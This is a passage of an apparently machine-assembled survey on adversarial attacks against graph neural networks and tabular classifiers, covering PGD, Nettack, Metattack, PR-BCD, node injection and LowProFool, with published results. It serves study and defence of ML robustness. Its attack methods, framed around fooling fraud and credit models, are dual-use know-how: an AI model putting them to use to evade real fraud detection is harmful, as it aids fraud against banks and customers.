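# Adversarial Examples in Graphs and Tabular Data

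## Background: adversarial examples, graphs and tables

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within set limits, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the usual illustration, an attacker shifts every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, and a network that had labelled the picture correctly now mislabels it. The idea predates image networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites work from 2004 on getting messages past the linear classifiers in spam filters. Images became the main focus about a decade later, after two research groups independently showed how to compute such alterations from a model's gradients, and most of the field's methods and benchmarks still come from image research.

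Many classifiers used in finance work on other kinds of data. A lender scores an application from a row in a table. A payment company judges an account partly by the accounts it trades with, and accounts joined by payments form a graph. In both cases, the motive for an attack is obvious. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes fraudsters who fake connections to several high-credit customers to get past a fraud detector. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fraudulent payment that passes as legitimate once its amount is changed from 100 euros to 101. Both are illustrations, not recorded incidents, and their realism is disputed.

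### Budgets and projected gradient descent

Take a classifier $f$, an input $x$ and its true label $y$. An adversarial example $x^{\text{adv}}$ meets two conditions:

$$\|x^{\text{adv}} - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x^{\text{adv}}) \ne y.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the most that the attacker may change the input. The subscript $p$ determines how that change is measured. With $p = \infty$, it is the largest change to any single coordinate. With $p = 2$, it is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, and with $p = 0$, it is the number of coordinates that differ, regardless of how much each one changes. Image researchers most often use $p = \infty$ and a budget of 8/255. Pixel intensities run from 0 to 255, so no colour value may change by more than eight steps, about 3% of its range.

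To find such an input, attackers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L$ for its loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse), $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed perturbations and $\alpha$ for the step size. The attacker determines whether raising or lowering each coordinate would increase the loss, then moves every coordinate by $\alpha$ in that direction. If the new point is outside the perturbation budget, the projection $\Pi$ moves it to the nearest permitted point. The attacker then repeats the procedure from the resulting point. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of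 size $\varepsilon$.

The loss of a neural network has many local peaks, so PGD could get stuck on a poor one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The peaks they found were far apart but had nearly the same height, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from two image datasets, and they did not prove the conjecture.

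PGD requires the model to have a useful gradient with respect to its input and every point within the budget to be a legitimate input. Images meet both conditions, and slightly darkening a pixel, for example, still gives a valid image. Graphs and tables can fail the second condition, because an edge either exists or does not, and a marital-status field cannot take the value 0.3.

### What the attacker controls and knows

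In an evasion attack, the attacker alters only the input to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the model's training data. For example, a fraudster who changes the details of a payment is attempting evasion, while one who adds fake records of good customers to the bank's training data is attempting poisoning.

Attacks fall into three categories based on how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST says these attacks are still worth studying because they show how a system performs against a worst-case attacker. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be scores or just final labels. A grey-box attacker has knowledge between these extremes, such as the training data but not the parameters. NIST adds that grey-box attackers often know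 how raw records are converted into the model's features, which matters in finance, where this conversion involves a lot of processing.

Without the parameters, an attacker can still query the model repeatedly and adjust the input by trial and error. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That many are easy to send to a public image service, but a bank would be more likely to notice a thousand trial payments from one customer. Alternatively, the attacker can train a surrogate model on similar data, run a white-box attack against it, and submit the results to the real system. This works only to the extent that the examples transfer, meaning that those that fool the surrogate also fool the real system.

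The word "targeted" causes confusion between the two literatures. In research on images and tables, a targeted attack aims to produce a particular wrong label. Jin and colleagues, like most writers on graphs, use the term for an attack on particular nodes, whatever wrong label results.

Against evasion, the main defence is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues set out as a min-max problem. For a training set of $n$ examples it reads

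$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i).$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the allowed change $\delta_i$ that most increases the loss on each training example $x_i$ with label $y_i$. In the outer minimum, the developer chooses parameters that keep the loss low even under these worst changes. In practice the developer runs PGD against the current model, updates the parameters on the attacked inputs with their correct labels, and repeats. If the inner loss were small everywhere, no allowed change could fool the model. However, PGD only approximates the inner maximum, and the formula does not cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, also estimate that with the usual ten PGD steps, each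 training iteration takes nine times as much computation as a normal one.

### What image research found

Most of the figures below concern CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, with 10,000 test images. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks published defences on it using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, at the budget of 8/255. In April 2026 the top-ranked network was one by Bartoldson and colleagues, which classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under attack. It was still first in Croce and colleagues' package listing in May and in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a paper from June. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 scores 44.04% on the same test, about thirty points lower.

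Undefended networks fail almost completely. The ordinary network that RobustBench keeps as a baseline gets 94.78% of clean images right and 0.0% under attack.

Adversarial examples made against one model can also fool another. The 2017 network classifies about 87% of clean images correctly. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, its accuracy fell to 46% under a white-box attack and to just over 64% when the attacker had no access to it, so lack of access reduced the damage by a little under half. Transferred examples occasionally work better than direct attacks. One defence listed on RobustBench, built on top of an existing robust network, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% on examples made against the underlying network.

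Adversarial training helps, but it lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The size of the loss depends on the comparison. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of matching architecture and found a mean loss of 7.59 percentage points. More than half of those matches were approximate because nobody had published a clean accuracy figure for the exact architecture; the mean loss across the 41 exact matches was 7.92 points. The mean gap to the best ordinary classifier of any design was 12.01 points, but that figure includes differences unrelated to robustness. The strongest robust models lose less accuracy, partly because they are very large and trained on huge amounts of synthetic data (300 million extra images for the current leader).

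Many defences looked good only because nobody had attacked them properly. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, and NIST cites work by Tramèr and colleagues that broke 13 published defences in this way. Some defences merely make gradients hard to compute, which stops PGD without making the model any sturdier. For that reason Croce and colleagues exclude models with random behaviour or without usable gradients, and still invite adaptive attacks on the rest. The second entry on their list shows why. MeanSparse adds an extra operation to the leading network, and AutoAttack gave the result 75.28%, apparently a new record. An attack that swapped in an approximation of the awkward operation when computing gradients cut this to 73.10%, slightly below the network without the addition. (Bunzel still calls it the most robust model, on the uncorrected figure.)

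The last finding is closer to an assumption that a small enough change leaves the true label intact, so a changed prediction must be an error. This mostly holds for pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network and showed them to three people and to GPT-4. They judged 727 of them invalid because the picture either no longer showed anything clear or now showed something else. If the images that the network got right were all still recognisable, about 7% of the full attacked test set was invalid. On the same assumption, they estimated human accuracy on that set at 90.46%. The exercise was small, and all three people belonged to the research team. The attack was also aimed at a very robust network, and they cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks misled people more readily than attacks on ordinary ones.

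Researchers studying attacks on text had already given up the idea of an invisibly small numerical change, because an attacker can only swap, add or delete words and characters. NIST names this discreteness and the need to preserve meaning as the main challenge for attacks on language models and text classifiers.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. Jin and colleagues write it as a pair $G = (\mathbf{A}, \mathbf{X})$. The adjacency matrix $\mathbf{A}$ has a row and a column for every node, with $\mathbf{A}_{ij} = 1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. The matrix $\mathbf{X}$ holds one row of features per node. In a payment network, the nodes might be accounts, the edges transfers, and the features an account's age, country and average balance. The most common task is node classification, in which some accounts have a label such as "fraud"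 or "honest" and the model predicts the labels of the rest.

A graph neural network (GNN) does this by message passing. In each layer every node collects the current numbers of its neighbours, mixes them with its own, and transforms the result. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), the type that most attack papers test, one layer computes for node $u$

$$h_u^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{v \in \mathcal{N}(u)\cup\{u\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\, W^{(l)} h_v^{(l)}\right).$$

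The vector $h_u^{(l)}$ is the node's representation after $l$ layers, and $h_u^{(0)}$ is its row of $\mathbf{X}$. The set $\mathcal{N}(u)$ contains the node's neighbours, $d_u$ is their number plus one, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. Without the weights and $\sigma$, the layer would compute a kind of average over the neighbourhood. Two layers bring in the neighbours' neighbours, and three reach one step further.

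An attacker can therefore change the prediction for an account without touching that account, by altering something one or two edges away. A new edge also has more effect on a node with few neighbours. It can shift the average a long way for a node with two neighbours, but makes little difference for a node with two hundred.

The budget changes form as well. Jin and colleagues count altered entries,

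$$\|\hat{\mathbf{A}} - \mathbf{A}\|_0 + \|\hat{\mathbf{X}} - \mathbf{X}\|_0 \le \Delta,$$

where the hats mark the attacked graph and $\Delta$ is the number of changes that the attacker may make. (In an undirected graph one edge occupies two entries of $\mathbf{A}$; papers usually count it once.) They list three difficulties that images do not pose: structure is discrete, nodes are not independent of one another, and nobody can look at a graph and tell whether a change to it is noticeable.

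Averaging over neighbours helps only when the neighbours are informative. They usually are, because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class. Papers cite papers in their own field, and friends tend to resemble each other. A common measure of homophily is the share of edges that join two nodes with the same label. When this share is high, averaging cancels noise and strengthens the class signal. An edge between nodes of different classes weakens that signal by mixing the wrong class into the average. Fraud graphs may be less homophilous than citation graphs, because fraudsters have good reason to trade with honest people.

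Graph experiments also differ in what the model sees during training. In transductive learning, there is a single graph that includes the test nodes with their features and edges, and the developer withholds only their labels. In inductive learning, the test nodes or whole test graphs arrive after training, as when a bank must judge an account opened that morning. This difference affects how to interpret evasion results. A transductive model has trained on the clean version of the nodes that the attacker later alters, so a defence can appear to work only because the model has memorised the original graph.

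### Table rows and boosted trees

A row in a table describes one case, such as a loan application, and its columns hold different kinds of data. Income is a continuous number, the number of dependants is a whole number, and employment status is one of a few categories. Neural networks need numeric inputs, so developers convert the categories with one-hot coding, which gives each possible value its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. If the values are employed, self-employed and unemployed, an employed applicant becomes (1, 0, 0). A short PGD step might change this to (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which doesn't correspond to any employment status, and rounding it gives the original (1, 0, 0) again.

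Developers usually standardise the numerical columns by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that an income in the tens of thousands doesn't outweigh a count of dependants. Standardisation also determines how large a change the budget $\varepsilon$ allows in each column's original units. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 for every column, and the standard deviation is 20,000 euros for income and 12 years for age, the attacker may add 10,000 euros to the income and six years to the age. These changes describe a different applicant, although the same $\varepsilon$ can be a barely visible change in another setting.

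Many of the models that companies run on tables are not neural networks. Gradient-boosted trees build a prediction as a sum of small decision trees:

$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \nu\, h_m(x).$$

Each new tree $h_m$ is trained to correct the remaining errors of the current sum $F_{m-1}$, and the small factor $\nu$ limits each tree's contribution. A tree consists of threshold tests, such as whether income exceeds 32,000 euros. Between thresholds the output is constant, so the model's gradient with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot use it. The "gradient" in the name refers to how the model learns from its errors. An attacker has to search by trial and error or attack a neural surrogate and hope that the result transfers.

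### Measuring success

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong, and robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right. As Dyrmishi and colleagues note, the two add up to 100% only if the attack starts from inputs that the model originally classified correctly. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 rows correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 400 of those. The success rate is 50% over the 800 rows. Over all 1,000 rows, robust accuracy is 40%, and the success rate is 60% if the 200 rows that the model already got wrong count as successes. A success rate therefore means little unless the starting set is also reported.

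Accuracy is nearly useless for evaluating fraud detection. If one payment in a hundred is fraudulent, a model that approves everything is 99% accurate. Researchers therefore measure precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall, the share of all fraud that the model flags. Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more fraud but usually raises more false alarms. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of fraud in the data, here 0.01, so a detector with a PR-AUC of 0.4 can be useful. The important measure under attack is how far the PR-AUC drops.

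Jin and colleagues argue that small, well-chosen changes to the input can fool graph neural networks, as they can other neural networks, and Dyrmishi and colleagues say much the same of models for tabular data. Sceptics reply that nobody could carry out most published attacks. They say the attacks change the numbers a model receives (feature space) without checking whether any real payment or application (problem space) could produce those numbers and still obey the rules that genuine records obey (feasibility).

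## The case that the weakness carries over to graphs

The main evidence that graph neural networks (GNNs) share the weakness of image classifiers is that attacks on them succeed. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers developed ways to search for harmful edges, first on citation networks of two or three thousand papers and later on graphs with up to 111 million nodes. Ordinary GNNs failed on both the smallest and the largest of these graphs. Most experiments used academic data, and most gave the attacker a full view of the graph.

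### Reaching a node through its neighbours

Because a GNN averages over neighbours, a single new edge can change a node's label. Take a toy classifier that labels a node by the sign of the mean score over itself and its neighbours. The node scores 0.2 and its two neighbours score 0.6 and 0.4, so the mean is 0.4 and the label is positive. The attacker now links the node to one that scores −2.0:

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.6 + 0.4 - 2.0}{4} = -0.2.$$

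The label flips even though the node's own score and its two original edges have not changed. Deleting edges could not have flipped it, because the remaining scores would all be positive, and so would their mean.

Now give the node 20 neighbours, so that the mean runs over 21 scores, and keep it at 0.4. The scores add up to 8.4. Four new neighbours at −2.0 bring the sum down to 0.4, which is still positive, and the fifth makes it negative. In general, if $n$ scores have mean $m$ and each new neighbour scores $-s$, the attacker needs $k$ new neighbours, where

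$$k > \frac{n\,m}{s}.$$

With these numbers $k$ must exceed $0.2n$, so a node of high degree is safer from an attacker who can add only one or two edges. But because the required number of edges grows in proportion to the degree, high degree gives little protection against an attacker whose budget also grows with the degree, as in several of the attacks below.

A real GCN weights neighbours by degree, so a new neighbour with few edges of its own has more influence than a well-connected one with the same features. If the GCN has two layers, the attacker can also attach the hostile node to one of the target's neighbours, which then passes the effect on to the target, although averaging dilutes it twice.

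### Why edges are harder to search than pixels

Projected gradient descent relies on small steps, but an attacker can only add or remove whole edges. The gradient with respect to an entry of the adjacency matrix predicts the effect of a tiny change in that entry, not of a flip between 0 and 1.

The attacker also has far more pairs of nodes to choose from than the graph has edges. A graph with $N$ nodes has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, and the attacker may connect or disconnect any of them. Cora-ML, a citation network that many of these papers use, has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges but about 3.9 million pairs. An attacker who may change 5% of the edges has to pick about 400 of those pairs, and nobody can try every combination.

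Memory is also a limit. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, calculated the size of the full adjacency matrix at four bytes per entry. It takes 36 megabytes for Cora-ML, 115 gigabytes for arXiv, a citation graph with 169,000 nodes, and 24 terabytes for Products, which has 2.4 million nodes. Almost all of these entries are zero, and a list of arXiv's existing edges takes only 23 megabytes. But that list has no place for the gradients the attacker also wants for edges that do not exist yet.

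### Nettack: scoring one change at a time

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, presented what they describe as the first attack on GNNs for graphs with node features. Their method, Nettack, tries to get one chosen node misclassified. They found that gradients were a poor match for the true effect of flipping an edge, and sometimes had the wrong sign. Nettack therefore computes the true effect of each edge flip, on a model simple enough that this takes little computation.

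That model is a surrogate, a two-layer GCN without the non-linear function between its layers. The two weight matrices then merge into a single matrix $W$, and the class scores become $\hat{A}^2 X W$, where $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with each node linked to itself and with the GCN's degree weights. The attacker trains the surrogate on the clean graph, fixes $W$, and defines the loss for the target node $v_0$ as

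$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} \left[\hat{A}^2 X W\right]_{v_0 c} - \left[\hat{A}^2 X W\right]_{v_0 c_{\text{old}}}.$$

This is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the original class $c_{\text{old}}$. Once it is positive, the surrogate misclassifies the target.

Next, the attacker calculates what the loss would be after each permitted change. For an edge change, only the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$ matters, and Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of that row without multiplying the matrices again. Feature changes are easier because the surrogate is linear in the features, so the gradient gives the exact effect. The attacker makes the edge or feature change that gives the highest loss, then recalculates and repeats until the budget is used up. This greedy search is fast, but it can miss two changes that work only in combination.

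The last step is a test on an ordinary GCN. Zügner and colleagues also tried evasion, but they mainly report poisoning, where they train a new GCN on the altered graph, because their setting is transductive.

Nettack has two modes. In a direct attack, the attacker changes the target node's own edges and features. In an influencer attack, the attacker controls only other nodes, and every change must involve one of them. A fraudster who hijacked a few accounts could use this mode to change how the model classifies an account he does not control.

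Zügner and colleagues ran the experiments on two citation networks, Cora-ML and Citeseer (2,110 nodes), and on PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs. In each of five random splits of the data, they attacked 40 nodes that the surrogate had classified correctly: the 10 it classified with the most confidence, the 10 with the least, and 20 chosen at random. The budget was the target's degree plus two, and a statistical test kept the graph's degree distribution close to the original. For influencer attacks, they gave the attacker five random nodes from the target's neighbourhood. The table gives the share of targets that a retrained GCN still classified correctly.

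| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random edges to nodes of other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Nettack, direct | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Nettack, influencer | 67% | 62% | 86% |

Direct attacks succeeded almost every time, but the budget was generous. The attacker could make as many changes as the target node's degree plus two, which is enough to give the node more new neighbours than it had old ones. Under that budget, even adding random edges did serious damage. On Cora-ML, though, about three changes were enough on average to fool the surrogate. Influencer attacks were much weaker, and on PolBlogs they hardly worked.

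The results by degree agree with the toy example. Of the targets with one to five neighbours, 0.3% survived the direct attack, compared with 5% of those with more than a hundred. The well-connected nodes did only slightly better because their attacker could make over a hundred changes.

Zügner and colleagues also limited how much of the graph the attacker could see. A direct attack still did considerable damage when the attacker knew only the 10% of the graph nearest to the target. For an influencer attack, the attacker needed to know about 75% of the graph and make more changes.

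### Metattack: damaging the training

Nettack treats the surrogate's weights as fixed, although retraining on the altered graph will change them. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, dealt with the retraining directly. Their attack, Metattack, aims to lower accuracy across the whole graph and solves a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\hat{G}}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(\hat{G})\big).$$

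On the inner level, the developer trains the model on the poisoned graph $\hat{G}$ and gets the parameters $\theta^*$. On the outer level, the attacker picks the $\hat{G}$ whose $\theta^*$ performs worst. The attacker does not know the true labels of the test nodes, so he trains a model on the clean graph, uses its predictions as labels, and tries to make the poisoned model's predictions differ from them.

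The attacker trains a surrogate from random starting weights for 100 steps and keeps every intermediate set of weights. He then differentiates the final loss with respect to each entry of the adjacency matrix, applying the chain rule backwards through all 100 updates. This meta-gradient estimates how the final loss would change if that entry had been slightly different from the start. For an existing edge he reverses the sign, because the only possible change is to remove it. He flips the permitted entry with the highest meta-gradient after this sign change, then repeats the process with a new training run. A 5% budget on Cora-ML requires roughly 400 such runs.

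Zügner and Günnemann tested the attack on the same three graphs. The attacker knew the graph, the features and the training labels, but nothing about the model the developer would train. The table gives the share of unlabelled nodes that a GCN got wrong after training on the poisoned graph.

| Edges changed | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| 1% | 17.0% | 29.2% | 11.4% |
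| 5% | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 34.5% | 38.6% | 26.1% |

At 1% the attack barely affected the two citation networks. At 5% on Citeseer, the GCN did worse than a simple classifier that ignored the edges.

About 80% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were new edges, most of them between nodes of different classes, as homophily would suggest. But that pattern alone doesn't explain the damage. Zügner and Günnemann compared Metattack with DICE, a baseline that uses the true labels of all nodes to delete random edges within classes and add random edges between them. At a 5% perturbation rate on Cora-ML, DICE raised the error only from 16.6% to 18.0%. They looked for features that set Metattack's edges apart, such as the degrees of the nodes they joined, but found only slight tendencies and left open what makes those edges more harmful.

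In another of their experiments, the attack did almost all its harm through training and barely affected a model trained beforehand. They poisoned Cora-ML by changing 25% of its edges. A GCN trained on the clean graph scored 85% on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one. A GCN trained on the poisoned graph scored only about 50%, even when tested on the clean graph.

Metattack also needs a gradient for every pair of nodes. Zügner and Günnemann estimate that this limits it to graphs of roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card.

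### Projected gradient descent on edges

The mismatch between gradients and flips had suggested that image attacks would not work on graph structure. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, got round the problem by letting edges take fractional values during the search. Each pair of nodes $i$ gets a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the pair alone and 1 flips it. The attacker then runs the same kind of procedure as on images:

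$$s^{(t)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\left[s^{(t-1)} - \eta_t \nabla f\big(s^{(t-1)}\big)\right], \qquad \mathcal{S} = \Big\{ s \in [0,1]^n : \textstyle\sum_i s_i \le \epsilon \Big\}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $f$ is a loss that falls as the model makes more mistakes, $\eta_t$ is the step size, and $\epsilon$ is the number of edges the attacker may change.

The projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ first clips every value to the range from 0 to 1. If the total still exceeds the budget, it subtracts the same amount from every value and sets negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the total equals the budget. Suppose the budget is one edge and a gradient step produces 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 1.7. Subtracting 0.25 gives 0.65, 0.35 and −0.05, and setting the last value to 0 makes the total 1.

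At the end the attacker must again work with whole edges, so he treats the values as probabilities. In the small example, he would flip the first pair with probability 0.65 and the second with probability 0.35. Xu and colleagues draw 20 such samples, discard those over budget and keep the one that does the most harm. Because an entry can move gradually from 0 towards 1, the attacker recomputes its gradient along the way rather than relying only on its initial value.

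They tested this as an evasion attack on a GCN with fixed weights, using Cora, a close relative of Cora-ML, and Citeseer. Changing 5% of the edges raised the error on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%, and on Citeseer from 28.9% to 36.0%, or to 37.1% with a different loss. A greedy attack on the same model raised the error to 25.2% on Cora and 34.6% on Citeseer. DICE raised it to only 18.9% and 29.8%, so nearly all of the increase comes from the search. Metattack's edges raised it to 22.7% and 31.2%, and the smaller effect makes sense for an attack meant to work through training.

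Xu and colleagues also built a version that alternates between attacking the graph and retraining the model. Against retrained models, it performed about as well as Metattack, slightly better on Cora and no better on Citeseer. They caution that this comparison was not quite fair because the retrained weights may have been poor to begin with.

### PR-BCD: attacking graphs with millions of nodes

The method of Xu and colleagues stores a value for every pair of nodes, so it can only handle graphs up to about the same size as Metattack can. Until 2021, hardly anyone could check whether larger graphs were safer. Geisler and colleagues removed this obstacle with projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD). The attack draws a random block of pairs, say a million out of many billions, and computes gradients only for those. After each step it projects the values back onto the budget, as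 before. It keeps the pairs whose values are still above zero, dropping the lowest if these pairs fill more than half of the block, and replaces the rest with new random pairs. After a set number of rounds it stops drawing new pairs, refines the values it has and samples whole edges from them.

The memory the attack needs on top of the GNN depends on the size of the block rather than the number of possible pairs. In practice the block has to be larger than the budget, so memory grows with the number of edges if the budget is a fixed share of them. On a graph of any size, most pairs never enter the block. Geisler and colleagues found that PR-BCD still matched the full version on small graphs, and that on large graphs more rounds made up for a small block.

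Geisler and colleagues also found a fault in earlier attacks on whole graphs. All the nodes in a graph share one attack budget, whereas an image attack gives each image its own. The usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps rising as the model becomes more confident in a wrong prediction, so an attacker who maximises it uses many edge changes on nodes that are already misclassified. Geisler and colleagues replaced it with the hyperbolic tangent of the margin between the best wrong class and the true class. This function levels off far from the decision boundary, which directs the budget to nodes that are close to flipping. Losses of this kind could double the strength of an attack.

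On Cora-ML, with a budget of 10% of the edges, PR-BCD cut a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, while the full version of PGD cut it to 66.2%. The new results came from the larger graphs. On Products, changing about 2% of the edges brought accuracy below 60%, the accuracy of a neural network that uses only the features. On a graph of this size, 2% is more than a million edges, so the small percentage can be misleading.

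Attacks on single nodes avoid that problem because their budget depends on the target's own degree. Geisler and colleagues started from correctly classified nodes and let the attacker change half as many edges as the target had. Against a GCN, the attack succeeded for 65% of targets on Cora-ML and all targets on arXiv. With a budget of a quarter of the degree, it still succeeded for 92% of targets on arXiv. On Papers100M, a citation graph with 111 million nodes, the same smaller budget was enough for about 90% of targets against a simplified GNN built for very large graphs. The attack ran in 11 gigabytes of memory.

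These figures are the closest match to the image results, where the attacker also has a separate budget for each input and an undefended network gets 0% right. When the attacker could change the same share of a node's edges, the large graphs were more fragile than the small ones, which is evidence against the idea that a graph's size alone protects its nodes. However, the attacker knew the whole graph, the labels and the model, and Geisler and colleagues present the attack as a way to measure a model's worst case.

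PR-BCD has since become a common tool. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) adapts it to poisoning, and *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) uses it in an adaptive attack on a defended network for the arXiv graph.

### Attacks that need only the model's answers

All the methods so far depend on gradients or exact calculations, from either the real model or a surrogate. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018), which was concurrent with Nettack, uses reinforcement learning instead. Its program changes edges one after another and receives a reward of 1 if the classifier ends up wrong and −1 otherwise. To avoid scoring every pair of nodes, it picks one end of the edge and then the other, so the number of options grows with the number of nodes rather than with its square.

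Dai and colleagues' budget for node classification was the smallest of all, a single deleted edge within two steps of the target. Using only the predicted labels, the attack reduced a GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to 71.2% on Cora and from 71.6% to 62.7% on Citeseer. On a graph of one day's e-commerce transactions with 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards, where the GCN had to identify abnormal transactions, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 85.4%. Trying every permitted deletion lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 70.7%, 62.5% and 85.2%, so the attack did nearly all of the limited harm possible with one deletion.

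The rest of this work is open to the objection that changing an edge may also change the correct label. Another of their tests avoids this problem. They trained a GNN to tell whether a random graph had one, two or three separate pieces. The true count can be computed exactly, and they allowed only edge changes that preserved it. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, the accuracy of the most accurate model they tested fell from 97.9% to 49.5%. The model's errors were therefore real, though the task was artificial.

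### Adding nodes instead of changing edges

Attackers often cannot change existing edges. A published paper's list of references is fixed, as Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*, point out, but anyone can write a new paper that cites it. In a graph injection attack, the attacker leaves the original graph alone and attaches new nodes to it:

$$\mathbf{A}' = \begin{bmatrix} \mathbf{A} & \mathbf{V} \\ \mathbf{V}^\top & \mathbf{A}_I \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{X}' = \begin{bmatrix} \mathbf{X} \\ \mathbf{X}_I \end{bmatrix}.$$

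The block $\mathbf{V}$ holds the edges between old and new nodes, $\mathbf{A}_I$ the edges among the new nodes, and $\mathbf{X}_I$ the new nodes' features. The budget limits the number of new nodes, the number of edges each may have, and the size of their features.

In the toy example, an attacker who can only rewire the graph has to find an existing node that scores −2.0, but one who injects nodes can create such a node, as long as the limit on features permits that score. Ordinary gradient methods also work on the features when they are continuous.

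Zou and colleagues prove that injection can in principle affect any model whose predictions depend on the edges but not on the order in which the nodes are listed. If the same node receives different labels in two graphs only because the edges differ, joining the graphs at that node gives it a single label, which must differ from its label in at least one of the originals. Adding the other graph's nodes to that original therefore changes the prediction. The result covers practically every GNN, but it guarantees only that some graph and some injection exist for which this happens, not that a few new nodes will be enough on a particular graph.

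The first injection attacks poisoned the training data. In NIPA, which Jin and colleagues describe in their survey, a reinforcement-learning program adds unconnected nodes and then chooses their edges and labels one at a time. *GANI* (2022) also covers poisoning and aims to lower accuracy over the whole graph.

A 2020 KDD-CUP competition tested attacks on models that had already finished training. Entrants could add at most 500 nodes to a citation network of more than 600,000. They saw the graph and the training labels, but not the models or the labels of the target nodes. Hundreds of teams submitted attacks, and according to Zou and colleagues, the best one lowered the defending models' performance by only 3.7%.

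Their own method, TDGIA, lowered it by 8.08%. It uses the graph's structure to pick the existing nodes whose predictions new neighbours can most easily disturb, and connects the injected nodes to those. It then optimises the injected nodes' features against a surrogate model and relies on the attack transferring to the target models. An 8% drop is small next to the results for Nettack or PR-BCD, but the attacker had no access to the models, the entrants had built those models to resist attack, and there was only one injected node for every 100 targets.

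Much of the later work on injection uses reinforcement learning. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) argues that methods that choose a new node's features before its edges may coordinate the two poorly. Its method learns from the attacked model's output scores and does not need the model's gradients.

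## The case that the weakness carries over to tables

An attacker faces fewer obstacles with a tabular classifier than with a graph. The model classifies each row separately, so the attacker can alter the target row directly, and many columns hold numbers that can be changed slightly. In experiments that allow free changes to those numbers, ordinary models fail nearly as often as undefended image classifiers. Boosted trees and neural networks both fail, although the size of the change needed differs greatly between datasets.

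### LowProFool: changing what an expert would not check

Dyrmishi and colleagues credit a short workshop paper, *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019), with first drawing attention to the weakness of tabular models. Its attacker is a bank customer who lies on a loan application. Judging a row of credit data takes an expert, whereas almost anyone can tell when a photograph looks odd. The expert will look hardest at the columns that matter most, such as income, so Ballet and colleagues want the attacker to change other columns, such as the number of pets in their illustration.

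Their attack, LowProFool, looks for a change $r$ to the row $x$ that makes this sum small:

$$g(r) = \mathcal{L}(x + r,\, t) + \lambda\,\|v \odot r\|_2.$$

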